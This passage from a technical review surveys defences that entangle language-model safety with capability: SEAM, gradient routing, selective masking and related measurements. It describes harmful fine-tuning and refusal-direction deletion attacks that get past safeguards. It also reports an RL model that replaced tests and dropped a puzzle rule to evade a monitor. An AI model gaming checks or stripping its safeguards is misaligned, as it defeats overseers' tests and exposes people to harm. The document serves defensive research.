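- Stability: before any attack, the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. It should also be no easier to jailbreak.
- Generalization: the defence works against harmful examples that the defender did not have, either from the same field or, more demandingly, from a different one.
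- Trainability: users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, but without it honest users would have a reason to undo the defence.

TAR is designed for weak resistance, because its threat model limits the attacker to a budget such as 500 training steps. The dispute over its drawbacks is about stability.

Resistance concerns only how harmful the model becomes. A model that stays harmless and useful after harmful training meets the condition, and so does one that produces gibberish. The conditions therefore allow for entanglement but don't require it, so a test of entanglement also has to measure general ability after that training.

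### How SEAM couples the gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built a defence that does aim to destroy general ability. Their method, SEAM, trains an already aligned model for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful questions and 4,000 ordinary instructions. It minimises a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(unlearning) + α *L*(refusal) + β cos(*g*ₐ, *g*_b)

By default, α is 1 and β is 0.01. The unlearning loss rewards the model for a high error on harmful answers. The model then starts further from those answers, so an attacker needs more training steps, and each extra step does more damage. A logarithm limits the unlearning loss, which could otherwise wreck the model before release.

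The refusal loss trains the model to answer harmful questions with refusals that GPT-4o wrote. Wang and colleagues call it the utility preservation loss, although it includes no ordinary tasks. They found that it kept the model's handling of harmful questions stable despite the unlearning loss. Without the refusal loss, general scores fell almost to chance, even before any attack.

The coupling comes from the last term, where *g*ₐ is the gradient for learning harmful answers and *g*_b is the gradient for learning ordinary ones. Their cosine is −1 when they are directly opposed, so minimising it pushes the gradients towards opposition. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. A training step of size 0.01 towards harmful answers then lowers the error on those answers by 0.01 and raises the error on ordinary tasks by 0.005. SEAM deliberately creates the kind of conflict between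 tasks that PCGrad removes.

Opposed gradients also give the overlap a favourable sign, which Young's tax rate cannot show because it is squared. With this sign, weakening safety makes the model less capable. The relation is symmetric, so a small step of ordinary fine-tuning should make the model slightly worse at producing harmful answers.

But the cosine depends only on the angle between the two gradients. If the gradient for ordinary tasks is small, as it usually is where the model already does well, a single step does little damage even if the two gradients are directly opposed. Serious damage requires them to stay opposed as the attack changes the weights, but the loss measures their opposition only at the model's current weights. Experiments are needed to show whether it lasts.

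Minimising the cosine also takes a lot of computation, because it requires calculating how each gradient changes as the weights change. A full table of those changes, called the Hessian, would have about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so Wang and colleagues avoid building it. They move the weights a tiny distance in a chosen direction, recalculate the gradient, and divide the change in the gradient by the distance. For each gradient, the chosen direction is the part of the other gradient at right angles to it, since only movement at right angles changes the angle between them.

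They prove that the error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance, but too small a distance causes rounding errors. Both a millionth and a hundredth worked badly in their tests, and they settled on a thousandth. The estimate takes four gradient calculations at every training step, two at the current weights and two after the small move.

### What SEAM costs before an attack

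On Llama-2-7B, the average score on four general tests fell from 51.6 to 50.8. The largest drop was on science questions, from 73.2 to 71.5, and the score on a truthfulness test rose slightly.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on harmless tasks to check whether it could still be trained. The SEAM version did about as well as the original at classifying film reviews and news stories, and better at following open-ended instructions. It did slightly worse on both mathematical tests, scoring 17.3% compared with the original's 18.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 43.3% compared with 44.7% after fine-tuning on questions about mathematics and logic. Medicine and law showed small gains.

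Three of the four newer models lost more. The table gives average general scores before an attack and after the strongest attack in the main series.

| Model | Original, before | SEAM, before | Original, after | SEAM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 53.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 56.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 25.7 |
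| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 26.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.3 points, about a tenth of its score, before anyone attacked it. Part of this may be an ordinary alignment tax, because the newer models started much less safe than Llama-2 and SEAM also had to train them to refuse. But Qwen2.5-3B started the least safe and lost only 0.8 points, so the amount of refusal training does not explain the differences between models.

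Within each family, the larger model lost more. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the loss from coupling disappears as models get larger. Wang and colleagues did not test very large models.

### What happens under attack

The standard attack fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful examples at one of five strengths. It raised the original Llama-2's harmfulness score from 5.0 to between 47 and 81 out of 100 and hardly changed its general scores. With SEAM, the harmfulness score never exceeded 5.5. After the weaker attacks, the SEAM model still refused harmful requests but had lost some ability. The strongest attack reduced its average general score to below 30, close to the score for guessing on four-option questions. When asked a harmful question, it then produced strings of small words and punctuation, so its harmfulness score of 0.0 reflects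 an inability to write coherent text.

Good evidence links this collapse to the coupling term. When Wang and colleagues removed the term, attacks left general scores largely unaffected. When they cut its weight to a hundredth of the default, one strong attack succeeded, raising the harmfulness score to 67.5 while leaving the general average at 47.3. At a tenth of the default weight, the model collapsed under the same attack.

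Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 while its general average stays above 30. They report that no attack achieved this in the main series on Llama-2, but three of their later results meet the definition. Under medium-strength attacks, Llama-3.2-3B reached a harmfulness score of 17.5 with a general average of 40.4, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6 with 35.5. The third comes from a generalization test in which they trained SEAM on half of the harm categories and attacked with the rest. The weakest attack in that test left Llama-2 with a harmfulness score of 11.7 and a general average of 49.7.

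These breaches are modest compared with the scores of about 78 that the two newer models received under the same attacks without SEAM. The classifier that produced the scores also tends to react to affirmative words such as "sure", and GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, rated the content in the main Llama-2 tests as less harmful. But several attacks designed with SEAM in mind produced harmfulness scores between 9 and 10, just under the limit, with general averages of about 39 to 45. That margin is narrow given that SEAM's developers chose both the attacks and the limit. Wang and colleagues themselves cite outside tests in which most earlier defences failed against stronger attacks.

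They also tried to repair a destroyed Llama-2 by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, but its general average rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8. The difficulty of repair matters less because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep an untouched copy. When the model self-destructs, the attacker loses one training run, and the protection lasts only as long as every new attempt also fails.

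Wang and colleagues briefly describe three related methods that appeared at about the same time. CTRAP, like TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during the defender's training, but it simulates only one step. It trains the model so that this step would make it repeat a fixed word or symbol. SDD lowers the chance that a model gives high-quality answers while an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful data. TokenBuncher targets attackers who use reinforcement learning, which SEAM's tests did not cover.

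CTRAP and SEAM both try to ruin the model's general output, which would tie safety to capability. The resistance condition doesn't require that tie, because a model could satisfy it by giving poor answers only to harmful questions.

### What SEAM leaves separable

SEAM couples the results of training by pushing the gradients from harmful and ordinary data further apart. Wang and colleagues calculated the gradients of one weight matrix on 100 batches of each kind of data and plotted them in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped in the original model but lay in opposing directions in the SEAM model. Plots for other parts of the network showed angles of more than 90 degrees between the two groups.

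An examiner who had the weights could probably detect SEAM by making the same calculation and finding a strongly negative cosine. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not test detection. The examiner would need to find gradients that oppose each other, not just ones that differ, because harmful and ordinary data differed in every model, including the original, along the direction in which the gradients varied most. Wang and colleagues left out that direction for this reason. A negative cosine would show that someone had coupled the two kinds of training, but not which part of the network recognises harm or produces refusals.

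The refusal direction also remained separable in the SEAM model. An attack that deletes this direction, without any fine-tuning, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the original Llama-2. Coupled gradients protect only against attacks that train the model by gradient descent.

This failure falls outside the four conditions because *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* deals with supervised fine-tuning and explicitly excludes direct model editing. SEAM can therefore do well on all four conditions while barely hindering an attacker who edits the model directly.

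Wang and colleagues cut the deletion attack's success rate from 98% to 36% by training the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals that give reasons before declining. They report no general test scores for the combined version, so its effect on capability is unknown.

### How training shapes refusal

Two studies help explain why varied refusals might have this effect. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction in OLMo-2, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, to the repetitive way refusals begin.

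If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", each example pushes the model's last-layer activations towards the same vector, the one that makes "I" the most likely next word. Refusal ends up concentrated along that direction. If refusals begin in many different ways, the examples push the activations in different directions, and refusal spreads across them.

Labunets measures the spread with stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of changes divided by the squared size along their strongest direction. If all the changes lie along one line, the stable rank is 1. If they are spread equally over 16 perpendicular directions, it is 16. For the opening words themselves, Labunets proves a simple rule:

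stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening)

Sixteen equally common openings give a stable rank of 16. But if half of all refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 2, no matter how varied the other half are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset would therefore barely change the stable rank.

The rule covers only the training targets, so Labunets also tested what happens inside the model. In one experiment, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, refusal was spread over more directions in the middle and later layers, and deleting a single direction removed fewer refusals.

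These results come from one small model, and Labunets did not test attacks that delete several directions. The paper concludes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Spreading refusal over more directions makes it harder to delete with a single edit, but does not by itself entangle it with capability, since those directions may still be unrelated to the model's useful abilities. Labunets measured refusals and harmful answers but not general performance, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether removing refusal became more damaging to the model's abilities or only more complicated.

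In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how latent adversarial training changes the way a model represents refusal. This method disturbs the activations in a hidden layer while training the model to behave well anyway. Abbas and colleagues expected the disturbances to spread refusal over more directions, but the change was different.

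The experiment used three versions of Llama-2-7B. One had only its original safety training, another had also gone through latent adversarial training, and a third had gone through similar training that disturbs the numbers representing the input words. For each version, the researchers compared the activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and calculated how much of the variation in the differences lay along the two strongest directions. They then removed each version's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

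| Training | Variation along two strongest directions | Still refused after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 54% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed input | 49% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed hidden layer | 74% | 16.9% |

Disturbing the hidden layer had concentrated refusal. The refusal direction from this version was also the most effective one to delete from the other two. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to an attack based on its own activations. The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is within sampling error, so their data support only the weaker conclusion that the method did not help against this attack. The version with disturbed inputs did better, by a margin well outside sampling error. It also had the least concentrated refusal, which fits Labunets's findings, although three versions of one model cannot establish the link.

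The study also shows that judging entanglement by eye can be misleading. Abbas and colleagues measured the differences between paired instructions and found that latent adversarial training had made refusal easier to capture with a single direction. But when they plotted activations along the two directions of greatest overall variation, harmful and harmless instructions looked less separate after the training, which could suggest that it had blended the two together.

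### What the conditions leave out

None of the four conditions covers whether anyone can inspect the safeguard. Checking them would hardly have alerted a developer to the misleading plot. Like SpecDef, SEAM interferes with the fine-tuning that auditors use to measure a model's full abilities, but this does not count against it under any of the conditions.

Handing over the original weights is a less complete solution for SEAM than for SpecDef. SEAM changes both how the model responds to fine-tuning and what it has learned about harmful answers, so the original model is not an exact substitute for the modified one.

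An auditor without the earlier version could still delete the refusal direction, which would probably make the model compliant without triggering the collapse. An attacker can get around SEAM the same way. Adding the more varied refusals cut the success rate of that deletion to 36%, and would presumably make this test much less useful to the auditor too.

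## Experiments that force functions apart

SEAM makes harmful training destroy useful abilities. Other researchers have done the opposite and trained networks whose parts do separate jobs, so that an examiner can find a part, test it and delete it. Their experiments help measure how much separation reduces performance. Separation also allows a different kind of tamper resistance, in which the developer deletes a capability before release so that an attacker can't reactivate it.

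### Disentangled representations

A disentangled representation keeps each factor of the data in its own coordinate. For pictures of a ball, one coordinate might give the ball's size and another its brightness. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee finding such coordinates from unlabelled pictures alone.

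The theorem concerns factors that vary independently. For any such set of factors, infinitely many other sets of coordinates fit the data exactly as well, and in each of them every coordinate depends on all the factors. Suppose size, *s*, and brightness, *b*, each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new numbers:

*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2

The variables *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model can describe every picture just as well with *u* and *v* as with *s* and *b*, so the pictures alone provide no basis for choosing a pair. But changing *u* alone changes both the size and the brightness of the ball. To choose between the pairs, a developer needs labels or built-in assumptions about the data.

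Information can still be recoverable when coordinates are mixed. In this example, size equals (*u* + *v*)/√2, so a linear probe would recover it perfectly. The theorem also covers nonlinear mixtures, where a linear probe could fail.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 image models on seven datasets. Random starting weights and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the best models without labels. Greater disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

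Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether disentanglement helps. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) tested models on visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. Models that worked from more disentangled representations learned faster and from fewer examples. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero et al., 2021) withheld some combinations of familiar factors during training, then tested whether models could reconstruct them. The models generalised only weakly, however disentangled their representations were, even when they were given the correct factors directly. Disentanglement therefore helps little if the rest of the network cannot combine the factors in new ways.

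### Fractured and factored networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce a harmful kind of entanglement. They hypothesize that a network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces (fracture), and that pieces that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). The ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

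Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network produced each picture by turning a pixel's position into a colour. Users chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and one line of breeding produced a skull. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

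The two pictures looked identical, so an auditor who compared only the outputs would have missed that the networks worked differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing certain individual weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its output layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy setting and that other ways of using gradient descent might do better. The comparison also favours the bred network, because users kept choosing pictures whose small variations looked sensible. Their evidence on language models is thinner. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate circuits for the two versions would explain this, but so would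 a single unreliable circuit that some words disrupt.

Later experiments suggest that the contrast is less clear-cut. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models making the choices. A skull network from that run was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as an opening mouth.

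Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce partly factored networks under the right conditions. They repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the network's picture still showed the same object. Some weights passed this test, but none did when three standard pruning methods cut networks to the same size. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed from picture to picture.

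Two of the hypothesis's original proponents have since tested whether factored networks forget less. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, started with a simple V-shaped function:

|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

They built some networks by hand to compute the function this way, and trained others to fit it. They then trained both kinds on positive values of *x* only, for 20 rounds of moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps. The hand-built networks kept the original function much better on negative values than the others did.

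A simplified network that computes *k*[*a* max(0, *x*) + *b* max(0, −*x*)], with all three weights starting at 1, shows why. Training on positive inputs changes *k* and *a* but not *b*. If the training steps are small, *k* and *a* fall together, and both reach 0.5 when the slope on the right is 0.25. The slope on the left then has magnitude *kb*, or 0.5, so part of the change has carried over through the shared weight *k*. Training the right side back to a slope of 1 restores the left side too.

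This is close to what a defender wants from entanglement, but it depends on the two sides following a common rule. When Lehman and Stanley retrained the hand-built networks on a sawtooth pattern instead, the advantage disappeared. When they trained Picbreeder's skull network to draw an X on one side of the face, it forgot much of what it had learned, as did the networks trained by gradient descent.

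Spare capacity also weakened the effect. Adding unused neurons to the bred networks increased forgetting in every Picbreeder task, and adding more increased it further. The researchers think training builds new features in the spare neurons that don't use the network's existing structure. If large language models behave similarly, an attacker's training might work around a mechanism that safety and capability share instead of breaking it.

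### Networks divided into modules

A more direct way to separate functions is to penalise connections between groups of neurons. One simple measure of how well a network divides is the share of its total squared weight on connections within groups. This share is about one half for a network with two equal groups and no particular structure, and 1 if the groups don't interact at all.

Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a penalty of this kind in 2025. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, note that the penalty produced smaller circuits but did not make the clusters specialise more by task. An examiner would have less to read for each behaviour, but could not assume that each cluster did one job. The penalty rewards division but does not specify which function belongs in which cluster, so a version of the problem in Locatello and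 colleagues' theorem remains.

Labels can determine which part of a model learns each function, but a strict division can hurt performance. DEMix, an older design, gives each kind of text its own module in every layer. Roland and colleagues tested it on children's stories using a measure called the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.25 means that an ordinary model reaches the same prediction error after a quarter of its training. DEMix scored 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the special topics it was meant to retain. Roland and colleagues attribute these scores to the lack of a large shared module, which forced each small module to relearn basic language from its own limited data.

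### Models built to be readable

An OpenAI team instead removed most of the connections in the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

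They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They did this by fixing as many neurons and other components as possible at their average values while keeping the error on the task below a set limit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall prediction error. The quotation mark circuit had 12 components and nine connections.

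These circuits allow the kind of test an auditor needs. The model still performed the task when the researchers kept only the circuit, but did much worse when they removed the circuit and kept everything else. One model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

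For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read but raised the prediction error. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The 16-fold figure therefore compares models matched on ability, not on training compute.

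*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models had readable explanations, unlike in dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists the extra computation and the limit on size as open problems. The tasks, such as choosing a quotation mark that is either right or wrong, are also far simpler than refusal, which requires a model to judge many things about a request.

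An earlier design made some features easier to read without a large loss in performance, but possibly by hiding others. In *Softmax Linear Units*, from 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual non-linear step in a language model with one called SoLU:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the input to neuron *i*, and the sum covers all neurons in the layer. Strong inputs suppress weak ones. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). This discourages a network from spreading one feature thinly over many neurons.

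In blind tests, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU on its own made the models perform worse. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the activations, but rescaling can also amplify the weak signals that SoLU had suppressed. They warned that the network might still be using superposition for many features, which would now be harder to find. An auditor who read only the clear neurons could therefore miss important mechanisms.

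### Gradient routing

Gradient routing tells the network where to learn particular things but does not require every part to be readable. In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, choose a mask for each example that controls which parts of the network learn from it. In its simplest form, the update is:

new parameters = old parameters − η (*m* × *g*)

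where *g* is the gradient, η is the step size and *m* contains a number for each parameter. A 1 allows the usual change and a 0 prevents it. The network still computes its output in the usual way, so a masked part can contribute to an answer without learning from it. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to gradients as they passed back through the activations, which has a similar effect but also alters the updates to earlier layers.

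Gradient Routing first tested its method on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. During training, gradients from digits 0 to 4 were routed through the first 16 numbers and gradients from digits 5 to 9 through the other 16, with a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. To check the split, a separate network was then trained to reconstruct every digit from the second 16 numbers alone, which is a stronger test than a linear probe. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur each time.

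Routing also affected examples without labels. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the activations. After training, that coordinate was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed, an effect they call absorption. Once a part of the network specialises in a subject, related examples tend to use it and train it further.

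Cloud and colleagues turned this into a method for removing knowledge. They add neurons to certain layers, then train the whole model while steering what it learns from selected words in unwanted text towards the new neurons. They then delete those neurons and train the model briefly on the wanted text to repair any damage. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, treating stories about forests and trees as unwanted. When only some of the unwanted stories were labelled, the method worked better than filtering out the labelled ones.

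### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking. It directly blocks parameter updates throughout the network, so training on unwanted text disturbs the rest of the model less. They tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. The table shows how each kind of article trained the model.

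| Article | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network | Biology parameters only |
| Labelled as another subject | The network with its biology parameters set to zero | General parameters only |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | Both |

Biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues labelled a tenth of the remaining articles as general and treated the rest as unlabelled. The model learned from the general articles to work without its biology parameters. After training, the researchers permanently set those parameters to zero.

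They compared this with two kinds of data filtering, which removes unwanted text before training. Weak filtering removed biology articles, and strict filtering also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The next table gives the loss in each subject as a compute penalty. A 38% penalty means ordinary training would have needed 38% less computation to reach the same error.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
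|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Weak filtering | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking slowed general learning by about 6%, although the paper also reports 5%. The filtered models did better than ordinary training on general knowledge because they used the saved computation on more general articles. A developer who chose masking over weak filtering would therefore lose more than 6%. Losses were larger in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which share material with biology, and small in unrelated subjects.

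To test how deeply the method had removed biology, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text. The model needed 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology to bring its error down to that of an ordinary model, as did the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that edits a finished model, needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery took roughly two-thirds of that amount after masking and a tenth after RMU.

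Part of this resistance could have come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. To check, the researchers stopped training filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's, and then retrained them. At first, the masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one, but then the two converged. Some of the biology was therefore easier to recover than it appeared from the headline figure, but most of the resistance remained.

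Masking's main advantage over filtering is in handling mislabelled text. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage, the share of information from unlabelled unwanted text that reaches the parameters the developer keeps. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. In one run, the largest model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

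Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but all these models are tiny by current standards. English and Spanish are also easier to tell apart than a useful and a dangerous area of biology, which share much more vocabulary and reasoning.

### Larger models and unwanted behaviour

Roland and colleagues extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the model trains on virology text, the large shared core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only about half the time. Deleting the module then removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology.

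In an 800-million-parameter model, GRAM roughly matched separate models trained on filtered data, both in what it kept and in what it removed. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened as models grew, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. A simpler method, which trained the core on filtered text and then added a small LoRA adapter for each subject, did about as well. But GRAM's modules worked better together, and GRAM handled missing labels better. When half the data had no labels, its compute ratio on the removed subjects (lower is better) was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

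Removal was far less complete when subjects were similar. On children's stories, deleting a topic's module left a compute ratio of 0.77 on that topic, and brief retraining raised it to 0.86. Filtering did no better, at 0.78 and 0.87, because a model can learn most of what it needs for one topic from stories about others. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

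Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used routing to remove a behaviour instead of a subject. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic puzzles that required it to write both a solution and code to test the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, or by removing the rule against using a number twice. A monitor detected only replaced tests. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model removed the rule instead in about 26% of its answers.

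The GRAFT method does not change the reward. Answers that the monitor flags train only a set of added neurons that the developer can later delete. Other answers train both that set and a second set that the developer keeps. The second set also trains alone on separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat. Before the researchers deleted the first set, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting it reduced every kind of cheating almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers deleted the same neurons in a model trained without this routing, it still cheated about 22% of the time.

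Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded programming sessions, some of which contained cheating. After deletion, the model never cheated, even with prompts designed to encourage cheating, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions.

Separating functions seems much harder once a model has finished training. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested existing methods for finding and removing a capability in models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. No single method removed the capability selectively, withstood further attacks and also left neighbouring skills intact. After one kind of gradual edit reduced a model's ability to write Perl, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Four methods for locating the relevant weights or features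 either failed to beat untargeted edits or gave inconclusive results.

### What deletion can protect

Entanglement is meant to make a safeguard hard to remove, whereas gradient routing confines certain knowledge to a part of the model that the developer removes before an attacker gets the model. This suits knowledge that ordinary users don't need, such as specialist virology. It protects less when the attacker can supply the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this attack to work against their method, as it does against filtering.

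Routing also lets auditors measure what a model could do without its safeguards. In GRAM, examiners can compare the model with a module at zero and at full strength, because turning the module up restores the model's ability in that subject and leaves the core's performance unchanged. But the version from before deletion can understate what an unrestricted model could do. In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, that version had learned biology so poorly that its compute penalty was already 85%. Looser masking lowered the penalty before deletion to 30% but made removal less thorough, with a penalty of 88% after deletion.

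Refusals pose the opposite problem, because the attacker wants to delete what the developer wants to keep. If a developer routed refusals into their own module, anyone with the weights could switch it off, probably with little damage to the rest of the model. The developer could instead try to route the willingness to help with harmful requests into a module and delete that, but this willingness is largely the general habit of following instructions, which the model needs for everything else.

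Deleting knowledge can still make refusals less important. If an attacker removes the refusals from a model that never learned virology, the model will comply but can give little help with the subject. Deletion doesn't protect against fraud or harassment, because these require only ordinary writing skill, which no developer would delete.

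## Measurements of ordinary trained models

SEAM and gradient routing deliberately change how much safety and capability overlap. Most released models use neither method, and researchers disagree about how entangled safety and capability already are in them. Some find no part of a model devoted to safety, while others find that refusals depend heavily on one in seventy of its neurons, or on a single direction in its activations.

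### Updates from mathematics and from harmful data

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (an updated version of *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that safety is naturally entangled. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the weights before alignment training from the weights after it, then ranked the directions in each weight matrix by how much alignment had changed the weights along them. If safety has its own place in the weights, the top-ranked directions are the obvious place to look.

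They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. Each run produced a weight change, Δ. They kept only the part of Δ that lay in the top alignment directions and calculated its share of the total:

share kept = |*P*Δ|² / |Δ|²

Here *P* is the projection onto those directions. For example, if Δ were (3, 4) and the only alignment direction were the first axis, the share would be 9/25, or 36%.

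Harmful updates were not concentrated in the alignment directions. For both mathematics and harmful data, the share of the update that lay in those directions rose in proportion to the number of directions, and random directions contained just as large a share. This is evidence against harmful training working mainly by undoing alignment, because undoing alignment should have concentrated the harmful updates in the alignment directions.

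The parts that lay in the alignment directions affected behaviour more than random parts of the same size did. They improved mathematics more, and the harmful ones made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes in these directions have large effects of any kind, good or bad.

The difference was sometimes small. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2 1B scored 3.66 with three-quarters of the directions kept, compared with about 3.55 for two random selections. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one random selection scored slightly higher than the alignment directions. Selections this large overlap heavily, which limits how much they can differ.

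Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the alignment directions from the weight change. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, partly because discarding more of an update moves the model back towards its starting point. But removing the alignment directions reduced mathematical accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases. Examining each layer separately did not reveal a clearer separation between the two.

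### What the overlap measure misses

The same researchers compared the main directions of different updates without reference to behaviour. Their measure is equivalent to averaging the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces:

overlap = (1/*k*) Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

The θᵢ are the principal angles and *k* is the number of dimensions in the smaller subspace. The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. Two random sets of 400 directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would score about 0.1.

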